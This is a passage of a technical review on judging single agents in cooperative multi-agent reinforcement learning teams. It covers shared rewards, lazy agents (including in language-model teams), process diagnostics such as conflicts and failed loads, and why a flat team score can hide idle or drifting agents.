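# Evaluating individual agents in trained multi-agent reinforcement learning teams

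## Cooperative learning, team reward and the standard test environments

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment, and in cooperative MARL they all receive the same reward. Researchers have proposed the method for traffic signals, network routing and resource allocation, though they test it mostly in games and simulations.

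A single shared reward measures a team's performance without showing how much each agent contributed. If five warehouse robots make forty deliveries in an hour, the team's score is forty whether a particular robot made twenty of them or none.

### The shared-reward problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

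- a set of n agents;
- a set of states, where a state s is the full situation at one moment, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice per agent makes up a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function, which gives the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), one number for the whole team;
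- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each observation given what has just happened;
- a horizon H, the number of steps until the end, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

No agent has access to the state. Each has only its own observations, and since a single observation may leave out something that matters, an agent usually keeps a history hᵢ of what it has seen and done. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the rule that turns this history into a choice of action, or into probabilities over actions. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy π. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards, discounted or not, is the return. Training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return, which Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, write in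 essentially this form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

R has no agent index. Individual actions enter the formula only as parts of the joint action, so two joint policies with the same J are equally good by definition, even if every agent works in one and an agent stands still in the other.

Many algorithms also estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the expected return if the team takes a given joint action now and follows its policy from then on. Algorithms often use a version defined over a single agent's own actions.

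Exact solutions are feasible only for toy problems. With two agents, two actions, two possible observations and three steps, each agent can face seven observation histories, which gives 128 deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 joint policies. Adding a fourth step raises the number of joint policies above a billion. Researchers therefore use the joint policy that training produces, with no guarantee that it is the best one or that every agent contributes.

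### How the teams learn

Amato sorts the methods by who has which information, and when. They range from a single controller that chooses every agent's action using all the agents' observations to agents that each learn alone. The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), lies between these extremes. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts on its own history. Much of the central information goes into a critic, a learned function that estimates future return. The algorithm uses the critic to adjust the policies during training, and the trained team runs without it.

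Agents often share parameters, so one neural network controls them all. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, call this the norm in the cooperative literature. The agents then behave differently only because they receive different inputs, which are their observations and often a number that identifies the agent. An "individual agent" in such a team is a position rather than separate software, and every member shares any fault in the network. Li et al. (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that parameter sharing can make teams less robust to disturbance.

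Every method has to deal with credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the shared reward. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that an outcome such as a win holds enough information to do this, and adds that splitting the reward equally seldom makes sense. Poor credit assignment can produce a lazy agent, which contributes little because its teammates already earn the reward. The algorithms that recur in the literature differ mainly in how they assign credit.

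| Algorithm | How it learns |
|---|---|
| IQL (independent Q-learning) | Each agent estimates Q-values for its own actions from its own history and the shared reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. |
| VDN (value-decomposition network) | Each agent has its own value estimate, and training fits the sum of these estimates to the team's return. |
| QMIX | As VDN, but a "mixing network" combines the estimates in such a way that the team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. |
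| MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) | Each agent has a policy and a critic; in training, the critic takes the actions of all agents as input. |
| MAA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) | Agents make an action more likely if the return beat the estimate of a central critic, and less likely if it fell short. |
| MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) | As MAA2C, with a limit on how far one update can move a policy. |
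| IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) | As MAPPO, but the critic takes only the agent's own observations as input. |

The individual values inside VDN or QMIX do not measure what each agent contributes. VDN fits only the sum of the agents' estimates, so adding five to one estimate and subtracting five from another leaves the fit unchanged. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* that these algorithms learn all their parts together, which makes it hard to connect a specific action with a later reward, and that one algorithm's notion of credit does not carry over easily to another.

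### The test environments

Level-Based Foraging is a grid on which agents collect food. An agent can move to a neighbouring cell, stand still, or try to load food next to it. Agents and food items have levels, and agents can load an item only if the levels of those around it add up to at least the item's level, so some items need several agents at once. Agents receive reward when food is collected. Mahjoub and colleagues describe a score for each agent (the food's level divided by the agent's own), which evaluators can use to check estimates of individual contribution. Positions and levels change at random with every episode.

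In Robotic Warehouse, each agent is a robot that can turn, drive forward, and pick up or put down a shelf. It has a limited field of view, and another robot in its way can block its move. The robots must bring requested shelves to a goal and then return them to an empty place. Only a successful delivery earns reward, so the reward stays at zero for long stretches regardless of what the robots do.

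The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is within its sight range, and fights enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) lists the agent's actions as moving, attacking a target, stopping, and doing nothing (the "no-op"). The team earns reward for dealing damage, killing enemies and winning, according to *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025). The original battles are so predictable that a team can win by memorising which action to take at each step. A second version, SMACv2, therefore randomises starting positions and unit types. SMAClite and SMAX re-create SMAC without the commercial game engine.

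The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are simpler. Agents are dots that move on a plane and, in some tasks, send messages. In Simple Spread, they must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. They receive a reward at every step, which is higher when they are near the landmarks and lower when they collide. In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move knows the goal and must guide a listener through a narrow message channel. In Predator-Prey, predator agents chase prey.

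Google Research Football is a simulated football match in which each agent controls one player, who can run, pass, shoot, dribble and tackle. The basic reward is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. An optional version adds small rewards for bringing the ball closer to the opponents' goal.

The timing of reward matters when studying a single agent. In Simple Spread, a bad move lowers the team's reward immediately. In the warehouse and football environments, it may lower the reward a hundred steps later, or never.

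### How researchers usually judge a team

Gorsane and colleagues manually recorded how 75 papers on cooperative MARL, published from 2016 to 2022, evaluated their algorithms. Half of the papers used win rate, 31.3% used return and 14.6% used reward, all of which are team metrics. Of the 29 environments surveyed, 19 had only one type of metric, and 26 of the 75 papers reported no measure of spread.

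The survey also shows that algorithm rankings can depend on the choice of maps. The original SMAC experiments covered 14 maps, and QMIX beats VDN when the results from all 14 are combined. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the same data using only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the literature. The difference in performance disappeared, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience than QMIX.

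Their remedy is a standard protocol: ten independent training runs, 32 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint, confidence intervals, and always reporting the return alongside the environment's own metric. This advice is sensible, but all of it concerns the team's performance. They note that a shared reward leaves only one return to track and conclude that the statistical tools of single-agent learning apply exactly, which is true if the aim is to compare algorithms.

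Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that most of the problems remained. A later meta-analysis, *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pooled SMAC win rates from 22 studies for five algorithms on five maps. In 17 of the 25 combinations, at least 80% of the variation came from differences between studies rather than from sampling error. On one easy map, QMIX averaged a win rate of 88%, but the range expected for a new study extended below 50%. A published win rate is therefore weak evidence about the overall performance of a team that someone else has trained with the same algorithm, let alone about its individual members. Rankings also carry over poorly between tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent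 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many algorithms that had led on SMAC and Google Research Football may do worse than standard ones on other fully cooperative tasks.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for more recent years, so it is unclear whether the practice has changed. Cardei and colleagues write in 2026 that evaluation still rests mainly on aggregate outcomes, but they cite the 2022 survey for the dominance of these metrics, so this is not independent confirmation. Two recent papers do fit the description. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports team return on the particle tasks and win rate on SMAC, over five training runs. *MARPO* (2025) reports win rates for football. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, but they are probably typical.

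Criticism of how cooperative teams are evaluated has become more pointed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists reporting only reward among the common failures of evaluation. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) objects that environments are called "cooperative" whenever they have a shared reward, although a shared reward does not establish that the task requires the agents to help each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested part of this criticism in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory on 37 scenarios, and memory brought a reliable gain in only 43% of them. In the rest, a high return does not show that the agents had learned to infer what they could not see, which is supposed to be the hard part of a Dec-POMDP.

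### Three questions about one agent

Someone who has to repair, replace or vouch for one robot in a team needs to know what it does, what it contributes, and whether it caused a particular failure. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer another.

A warehouse team might have three robots, A, B and C, of which C never delivers anything. The logs might show that C moves up and down the far aisle and gets in A's way about twice an episode. Counts like this, computed from recorded episodes, are called process diagnostics.

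To measure C's contribution, we have to compare the team with one in which C is missing or acts differently. Without C, deliveries might fall because it had been moving shelves out of the others' path, or they might stay the same or rise. We can't tell which from the logs alone. The answer also depends on what takes C's place, since a robot parked in the aisle would still obstruct the others, unlike one taken away for repair.

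Suppose that in one episode A and C meet head-on at step 400 and deliveries stop. Replaying the episode from step 399 with a different move by C would help show whether C caused the jam. C's average contribution over a thousand other episodes would be very little evidence either way. C could add five deliveries an episode on average and still have caused this jam, or add none on average and not have caused it, because B had left a shelf in the only other way through.

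## How a good team reward can hide an idle or unstable agent

### Two delivery teams with the same score

Suppose each of two teams has two robots, delivers 10 parcels per episode and earns one point per parcel. In the first team, each robot delivers 5, while in the second, one robot delivers all 10 and its partner stands still. Both teams score 10, as would a team with any other split of the 10 parcels. Two robots can divide 10 parcels in 11 ways, and three robots can divide them in 66. Teams with the same split can also coordinate differently, for example in how often their robots block each other.

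The split starts to matter when a robot breaks down, for example if one robot fails at the start of the episode and the other does not speed up.

| | Split 5 and 5 | Split 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 10 | 10 |
| First robot fails | 5 | 0 |
| Second robot fails | 5 | 10 |
| Worst case | 5 | 0 |
| Mean over the two failures, if equally likely | 5 | 5 |

The worst case separates the teams, but the mean does not. This holds for any number of agents whose deliveries simply add up. If agent i delivers dᵢ parcels and the whole team delivers D, the team without agent i delivers D − dᵢ, and the mean over n equally likely failures is

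$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D-d_i)=D\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The split of deliveries among agents doesn't affect the average result of disabling one agent at random. It does affect the worst case, D minus the largest dᵢ, which is highest when all agents deliver the same amount. An evaluator who reports only the average will miss this difference, so the evaluator has to keep the results separate for each agent.

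Both assumptions in the example may not hold. Busy robots may wear out faster. If the busy robot accounts for three failures out of four, the uneven team's mean drops to 2.5 parcels, while the even team's stays at 5. The surviving robot might also speed up. If the idle robot can deliver as well as its partner and starts when the partner stops, the uneven team delivers 10 parcels whichever robot fails, which is more than the even team delivers. An idle robot may therefore be a useful reserve or no use at all, and the team scores 10 before any failure in both cases. Whether it can take over depends on what it learned in training, and there are reasons to suspect that an idle agent often learned very little.

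### How agents become lazy

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, the paper that introduced VDN. They first tried a fully centralised approach, in which a single learner controls two agents, and found that it often ended with one agent active and the other idle. Their explanation is that one agent happens to learn something useful first. When the other agent explores by trying actions whose results it does not know yet, it gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages it from acting before it has learned anything.

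In an example credited to Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis, a two-player football team earns reward for goals. One player becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so it learns to avoid shooting.

The team's return can rise while one player becomes idle. In an invented example, the stronger player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its teammate, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so the return rises as the weaker player stops shooting. But a player that never shoots gets no practice, and with practice it might have reached 30% too.

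The problem is worse when agents have limited vision, because an agent then receives reward for things its teammates do out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues call this spurious reward. If an agent stands still while its partner makes a delivery, the learning algorithm may attribute the reward to standing still.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed VDN as a remedy. It did much better than both centralised and independent learning across seven tasks, but it did not eliminate laziness. In the Fetch task, two agents pick up items on one side of a maze (3 points) and carry them back to the other (5 points), and the best plan is to take turns. On a map with a single narrow corridor, they report that VDN agents with separate networks still suffered from laziness, while agents that shared a network and received an identifier learned the task perfectly. Sharing helps because two agents with the same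 network and no identifiers must respond to the same history in the same way, so one can't stand idle in a situation where the other would work. Identifiers weaken this guarantee because they allow the agents to take different roles. The results for this comparison are team rewards averaged over ten runs, so readers have little way to check the diagnosis of laziness.

Later work counted what each agent did. In *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) studied lazy agents among independent learners, each with its own network. They continued this work in two longer papers that year, *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* and *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*.

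Pina and colleagues withhold the team's reward from agents that did not help cause it. Each agent i has a causality factor cᵢ, which is 1 or 0, and learns from cᵢ × r instead of the team reward r. The idea comes from Granger causality in statistics, where one series of measurements "causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other. In the simpler version, hand-written rules set the factor. In Predator-Prey, for example, an agent gets credit for a capture only if it had a prey in view one step earlier. In the second version, a neural network infers the factors from recorded episodes. Its factors matched those from the hand-written rules in 95% of cases for three-agent SMAC battles and 87% for five-agent ones, but only 68% in Predator-Prey and 67% in Lumberjacks, a game about felling trees together. Most of its errors gave credit where the rules gave none.

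"Causality" is a generous word for this. Granger causality concerns prediction, and the Predator-Prey rule checks what an agent saw rather than what it did, so an agent that merely watches a capture gets full credit. High agreement with such rules is weak evidence that the network has found real causes. The better evidence about laziness comes from simple counts of behaviour in teams trained without the factor:

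- In Predator-Prey, four agents hunt two prey, and each capture takes two agents. The independent learners' team reward ended only slightly below that of QMIX and of the agents with causality factors. In 50 recorded episodes, however, they caught fewer prey than the agents with causality factors, and some agents took little part.
- In a SMAC variant with five agents and a single enemy, only two of the five fired any shots in 300 test episodes. The other three roamed around.
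- In a warehouse where every box needs two robots, the fourth of four robots carried almost no boxes. This team also earned much less reward than one trained with the causality factor.

The warehouse result is the most worrying because the team clearly did worse, but the box count comes from one episode. The SMAC result comes from many more episodes, but a battle against one enemy does not need five agents. Pina and colleagues acknowledge this and note that these easier variants make laziness more likely. They object that the idle agents would be unable to help in a harder battle or in a new team. This seems plausible, but they do not report testing it by moving an agent to another team.

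It is also unclear how common such agents are in the wider literature, where the agents in most teams share one network. An agent in such a team can still be idle because of its position or its identifier. But the shared network also learns from its teammates' attempts, so the trap in the football example should be less severe.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

The same problem has appeared in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an existing method that trains two agents to solve mathematical problems together. A meta-thinking agent, which plans the solution and monitors progress, takes turns with a reasoning agent, which carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and training rewards every turn according to the final outcome.

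One might expect turn-taking to prevent laziness, because each agent has to build on what the other has just written. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each step influenced the next one:

1. They let the team solve a problem and chose one step, which might be a plan, a calculation or an empty reply.
2. They blocked the model's attention to that step, in all layers, so that the model could no longer draw on its words directly when producing the next step.
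3. They compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

A small divergence means the next step would have been much the same without the chosen step. Three teams were compared by their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems.

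| Team | Influence of the reasoning agent | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | Much lower than the meta-thinking agent's | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, plus instructions against trivial replies | Higher, but still below the untrained team's | 75.6 |

A difference of 0.6 points on 500 problems is only three problems, so the scores alone could not show that anything had gone wrong. The more important finding is that during training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the other agent's grew.

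On a wider set of seven benchmarks, training raised the two-agent ReMA team's average score from 50.2 to 52.0. A single agent trained on its own averaged 55.1, so the team did worse than one agent on average, though not on every benchmark. Looking only at the team's scores would miss this shortfall.

One transcript shows how an idle partner can do harm. The task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer. In a team trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, the reasoning agent listed the letters, found both repetitions and got the correct answer, 1,260. This is only one selected example.

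Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second, so all else equal, training reinforces the shorter attempt's turns twice as strongly. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns, so this weighting would favor them.

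This explanation is probably incomplete. Zhang and colleagues add that the formula penalises short failures less than long ones, but dividing by the number of turns gives each turn of a short failure a larger penalty than each turn of a long one. The formula should therefore favour short attempts only if they succeed often enough. Also, removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

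Their own method drops the division, rewards steps for influencing the next step, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It averaged 58.4 on the seven benchmarks. Both agents became more influential, as expected when training rewards influence directly, so the benchmark scores are more informative. Without the reward for influence, the score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3 to 45.3, which suggests that the team had been missing correct answers because one agent was idle. Influence is still different from contribution, since a misleading step can change everything that follows, while a correct check that confirms the plan may change little.

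### A reward that needs only one successful agent

Some rewards leave room for idle agents by design. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained "swarms" of small language models. The agents in a swarm are copies of one model that work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, and they may send each other messages. All agents receive the same reward:

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u)$$

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each of the N agents has the same limit on the tokens (pieces of text) it can generate, and u is the fraction of the combined limit that the team used. A successful team receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty that grows with u, up to 0.25, and a failed team receives 0.

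Suppose one of four agents finds the answer with half of its token allowance while the other three do nothing. The team has used an eighth of its total allowance and receives a reward of about 0.97. If the other three also each use half of their allowance without contributing anything, the reward is 0.875. Apart from the small token penalty, the reward is the same whether or not those three help. An agent that contributes nothing lowers a successful team's reward by at most 0.25/N, even if it uses its whole allowance. That is about 0.06 in a team of four and 0.016 in a team of sixteen.

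Jha and colleagues had good reasons for this choice. Adding up the agents' successes would have rewarded larger teams merely for their size, and averaging them would have given each agent an incentive to solve the problem separately. They also did not assign credit within the team. For each problem, they compared eight independent attempts and reinforced everything that the members of the better teams wrote, including any useless text by an agent whose teammate found the answer. Over many attempts, the reinforcement of behaviour that is equally common in successful and failed teams should cancel out, but a useless agent still has little incentive to change.

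The reward can even be higher when an agent stays idle. Suppose each agent in a team of eight solves a problem with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and uses its whole token allowance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and the expected reward is about 0.707. If one agent does nothing, the chance of success drops to about 92%, but the saved tokens raise the expected reward to about 0.717. In practice a search can stop once one agent succeeds, which changes these figures, but each additional agent still adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

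Whether a good team reward can hide an idle or unstable agent depends on the task. In one experiment by Jha and colleagues, each agent held a private number, and the team succeeded only if some agent submitted the complete sorted list. Early in training, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, each agent broadcast once in about 80% of the teams, and teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Jha and colleagues also trained agents that earned reward only for their own correct answers. Those teams succeeded 13% of the time, and many of their agents stopped sending anything, because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates.

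A shared reward can therefore correct idleness instead of encouraging it, as it did here because the team could not succeed without every member. In the other experiment, a search through a tree of rooms, any agent could find the exit alone. The same reward does leave room for an idle agent in that task, and individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. These results come from one training run per condition and models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may change with more runs or other models.

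### A stable score from unstable agents

A team's score can level off while its members are still changing. In *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, Abdallah (2009) objected to the common practice of treating a flat performance curve as evidence that a team has finished learning.

The experiment simulated 100 agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Tasks arrived at the 16 agents in the centre. An agent could add a task to its own queue and carry it out itself, or pass it to a neighbour. Messages between neighbours took two time units. The performance measure was the average time from a task's arrival to its completion, including travel and waiting. Agents could not see each other's queues and learned only from reports of how long their tasks had taken.

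Abdallah compared two learning algorithms, WPL and GIGA-WoLF, for 200,000 time steps. The average service time levelled off quickly under WPL and after about 75,000 steps under GIGA-WoLF. Abdallah then measured the entropy of the agents' policies, which is high when an agent spreads its choices over many options and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The average entropy had levelled off under WPL but was still falling under GIGA-WoLF, so those agents were still changing their behaviour even though the service time had been flat for over 100,000 steps.

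In a longer run of 600,000 steps, GIGA-WoLF's service time slowly began to get worse after about 250,000 steps, while its entropy kept falling. WPL remained stable on both measures. An evaluator who stopped at 200,000 steps and looked only at service time would have approved both algorithms.

Abdallah does not establish the cause. The agents may have become too predictable. Abdallah notes that an agent which always chooses the same neighbour does badly at this kind of problem, because it keeps sending tasks there until it receives information that the queue has grown. Falling entropy means agents are moving towards this behaviour. The system may have had enough spare capacity to absorb the effects for a long time before it ran out.

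This result comes from a single simulated problem. Unlike the cooperative teams described earlier, its agents each received their own feedback instead of a shared reward, and they never stopped learning. Freezing the policies at 200,000 steps would have ended the drift there. The result therefore applies most directly to teams that keep learning in use, and to deciding when to stop training. Abdallah also asks how long a measure has to stay flat before we can call a team stable, and reports that no theory answered this.

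*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) proves, for a single agent in an ordinary decision problem, that if the agent's behaviour settles, its performance settles too. Reading a flat performance curve as proof of stable agents assumes the converse, which does not hold. The delivery robots, for example, could drift from a 5–5 split to a 10–0 split over several weeks and still deliver 10 parcels every day.

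### When the team's return is enough

Abdallah mentions the objection that global performance may be all that matters in a cooperative system. This objection has support in what Kapoor calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. On this view, an idle agent is a fault only if it lowers the return. If idle robots waste electricity, the designer should subtract the cost of electricity from the reward, much as Jha and colleagues subtract a penalty for tokens.

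Idleness can also be an agent's best choice. In a warehouse with one narrow aisle, a second robot may help most by staying out of it. A team that needs two agents to defeat one enemy gains little from three more. An agent that seems to hurt the team may even be essential to it. Sunehag and colleagues designed a game called Checkers in which one agent earns the team 10 points for each apple and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the team does best if the second agent clears a path by eating lemons and leaves the apples to the first. The second agent's own points are then negative, and an evaluator who ranked agents by their own points might remove it, even though it makes the team's high score possible.

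The reply is correct as long as the team, its policies, the task and the circumstances stay the same, and the reward captures everything that matters. Someone who needs 10 parcels a day, and is certain neither robot will ever fail or move to another site, has no reason to care which one does the work.

The last condition is hard to meet. In the delivery example, adding breakdowns to the episodes isn't enough, because the expected number of parcels after a random failure is 5 for both teams. The designer also has to penalize days without any deliveries. A 3-point penalty lowers the uneven team's mean to 3.5 and leaves the even team's at 5. The return can therefore distinguish the two teams, but only if the designer anticipated this difference and chose a penalty for it.

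Researchers disagree about whether designers can capture everything they care about in a reward. Kapoor reports that there is no convincing consensus on the reward hypothesis, and that rewards in the literature have stayed fairly simple because attempts to model every dependency soon become messy. The basic rewards in the standard test environments are also fairly simple, and none includes a term for whether an idle agent could take over.

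## Observing what each agent does in recorded episodes

An evaluator can look for problems that the designer couldn't build into the reward by recording episodes and counting what the agents did. A typical log lists every agent's position and action at every step. Most counts require no retraining or access to the neural networks, and the evaluator can reuse old logs to investigate new questions.

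### Conflicts in a task-allocation testbed

Cardei and colleagues propose the most systematic version of this approach. They sort process diagnostics into four dimensions:

- interference and redundancy, where agents block or duplicate each other's work;
- coordinated task completion, or how often joint work succeeds;
- participation and division of labour, or how useful work spreads across agents, tasks and partners;
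- coordination efficiency, or what success costs in wasted actions, waiting and delay.

The evaluator first looks for moments when the agents' decisions depend on each other, then picks events to count at those moments. Where possible, the evaluator divides the count by the number of such moments, since agents have more chances to conflict in a longer episode.

Cardei and colleagues built the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT) to make these moments easy to find. Agents on a grid choose tasks, travel to them and spend a fixed number of steps working there. An agent keeps its task until it finishes. If several agents choose the same task at once, the closest one gets it and the others lose that step. The agents all see the full state and can't collide, so the only coordination they need is to choose different tasks.

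Let nₜ(j) be the number of agents that choose task j at decision step t. The number of assignment conflicts is the number of tasks that more than one agent chose:

$$K_t=\sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j)>1]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Forced idling, Fₜ, is the number of agents that lose out to a closer teammate. Assignment diversity, Dₜ, is the number of different tasks the agents end up with. Because one agent keeps each chosen task, we can write both in the same notation:

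$$F_t=\sum_j \max(n_t(j)-1,\,0), \qquad D_t=\sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j)\ge 1]$$

If three of five agents choose task 1 and two choose task 2, there are 2 conflicts, 3 idle agents and 2 assignments. If all five choose task 1, there is 1 conflict but 4 idle agents. The conflict count can therefore fall as coordination gets worse, which is a good reason to report forced idling as well.

Assignment diversity is less useful because, as published, it adds almost no information about the division of labour beyond what throughput (tasks completed per step) provides. Each task is assigned once, so the values of Dₜ over a completed episode always add up to the number of tasks. The published diversity per agent is therefore almost exactly throughput divided by the number of agents. For IQL with three agents and 12 tasks, throughput is 0.354, or 0.118 per agent, and the published diversity is 0.119.

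### Equal returns, unequal conflicts

Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine algorithms on each of nine configurations of STAT, with five runs each. This gave 276 pairs of algorithms trained on the same configuration. In 121 pairs, the mean returns were within 1% of each other. Of these, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling, and 31 of the 38 also differed at least twofold in conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold on one or both measures.

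These comparisons are not independent, because the published figures for MAPPO and IPPO are identical in seven of the nine configurations. This is possibly because IPPO's critic has the same information as MAPPO's when every agent sees the full state. In those seven configurations, comparing both algorithms with a third counts the same gap twice. Some gaps may also be noise. On the smallest grid, with three agents and six tasks, DQN (a single learner that chooses the joint action) had 2.3 times IPPO's conflict rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

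Other gaps are too large to be noise, such as this one with five agents and 100 tasks:

| | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 6,090 | 6,106 |
| Conflicts per decision step | 0.016 | 0.101 |
| Forced idling per decision step | 0.017 | 0.154 |
| Tasks completed per step | 0.198 | 0.203 |

The IQL agents idled nine times as often per decision, yet they finished slightly sooner. At 0.203 tasks per step, 100 tasks take about 490 steps, or about 2,450 steps of work across five agents. At least one agent gets a task at each decision step, so there are at most 100 decision steps, and the team loses at most about 15 steps of work to conflicts, less than 1% of its time. The difference in idling did not show in the return because it hardly mattered for this task. It would matter more if agents discovered conflicts only after travelling to the task.

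Cardei and colleagues tested whether agents clash only because the reward does not penalise it. With five agents and 12 tasks, they subtracted a point in training for every agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a version of DQN that can handle larger teams), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL. The return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Even with the penalty, IQL's conflict rate was three times FDQN's, so the missing penalty does not explain most of the difference between algorithms. Cardei and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who looked only at return would have missed the change in behaviour. They are right, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that conflicts have little effect on return in STAT.

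Process measures can also explain a change in return. When the MAPPO team grew from three agents to five, with 12 tasks, its return fell from 513 to 507, although it completed tasks 37% faster. The team loses a point for each agent on nearly every step, so it lost more points with five agents working for about 22 steps than with three working for 29. Conflicts per decision step also rose, from 0.14 to 0.22.

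### Failed loads and blocked robots

In Level-Based Foraging, Cardei and colleagues count a load as failed when the agents attempting it have a combined level too low for the food item. Some of these are synchronisation failures, in which the agents next to the food could have loaded it if all of them had tried. In the two-agent version with full vision, MAPPO and IQL earned nearly the same return (0.984 and 0.994), but 53% of MAPPO's attempts failed, compared with 19% of IQL's, and IQL collected food 16% faster. With limited vision, returns were again similar, and the failure rates were 51% for MAPPO and 24% for IQL.

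Only 3.4% of MAPPO's attempts with full vision were synchronisation failures. So in most of its failures, the agents beside the food could not have loaded it, for example because one agent was trying alone while its partner was still on the way. An agent that has to wait loses nothing by trying, so a high failure rate need not mean poor coordination. The MAPPO team's slower collection is better evidence that it was less efficient.

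A low failure rate is not conclusive evidence of good performance. With three agents and full vision, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed loads, 21%, but collected only 0.16 food items per episode, compared with 2.96 for MAPPO.

The same problem arose in Robotic Warehouse. In the larger of two layouts, with four robots, a teammate or another obstacle blocked only 0.16% of the MAPPO robots' attempts to drive forward, compared with 2.3% for IPPO. But the MAPPO team made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team made 2.7. Robots that do little useful work may rarely get in each other's way. Cardei and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting any process measure without also looking at the team's results.

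The software records zero steps per delivery for an episode without deliveries, which can also mislead because the zeros lower the average. MAPPO had many of these episodes in this warehouse, so it may not be three times as fast as IPPO, despite averaging 42 recorded steps per delivery to IPPO's 132.

### From team measures to single agents

Most of these measures describe only the team, even though the logs record what each agent did.

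| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, forced idling, assignment diversity, throughput (STAT) | Choices and completed tasks, over all agents | Team |
| Failed loads, synchronisation failures and delays (foraging) | Attempts and waiting times for each food item | Team |
| Blocked moves, no-op rate (warehouse) | Actions, over all robots | Team |
| Participation balance (foraging) | Successful loads by each agent | Individual counts, combined |
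| Partner diversity (foraging) | Different teammates each agent loaded food with | Individual counts, combined |
| Spread of deliveries (warehouse) | Deliveries by each robot | Individual counts, combined |

For participation balance, let cᵢ be the number of successful loads in which agent i took part, pᵢ its share of the total of these counts, and N the number of agents:

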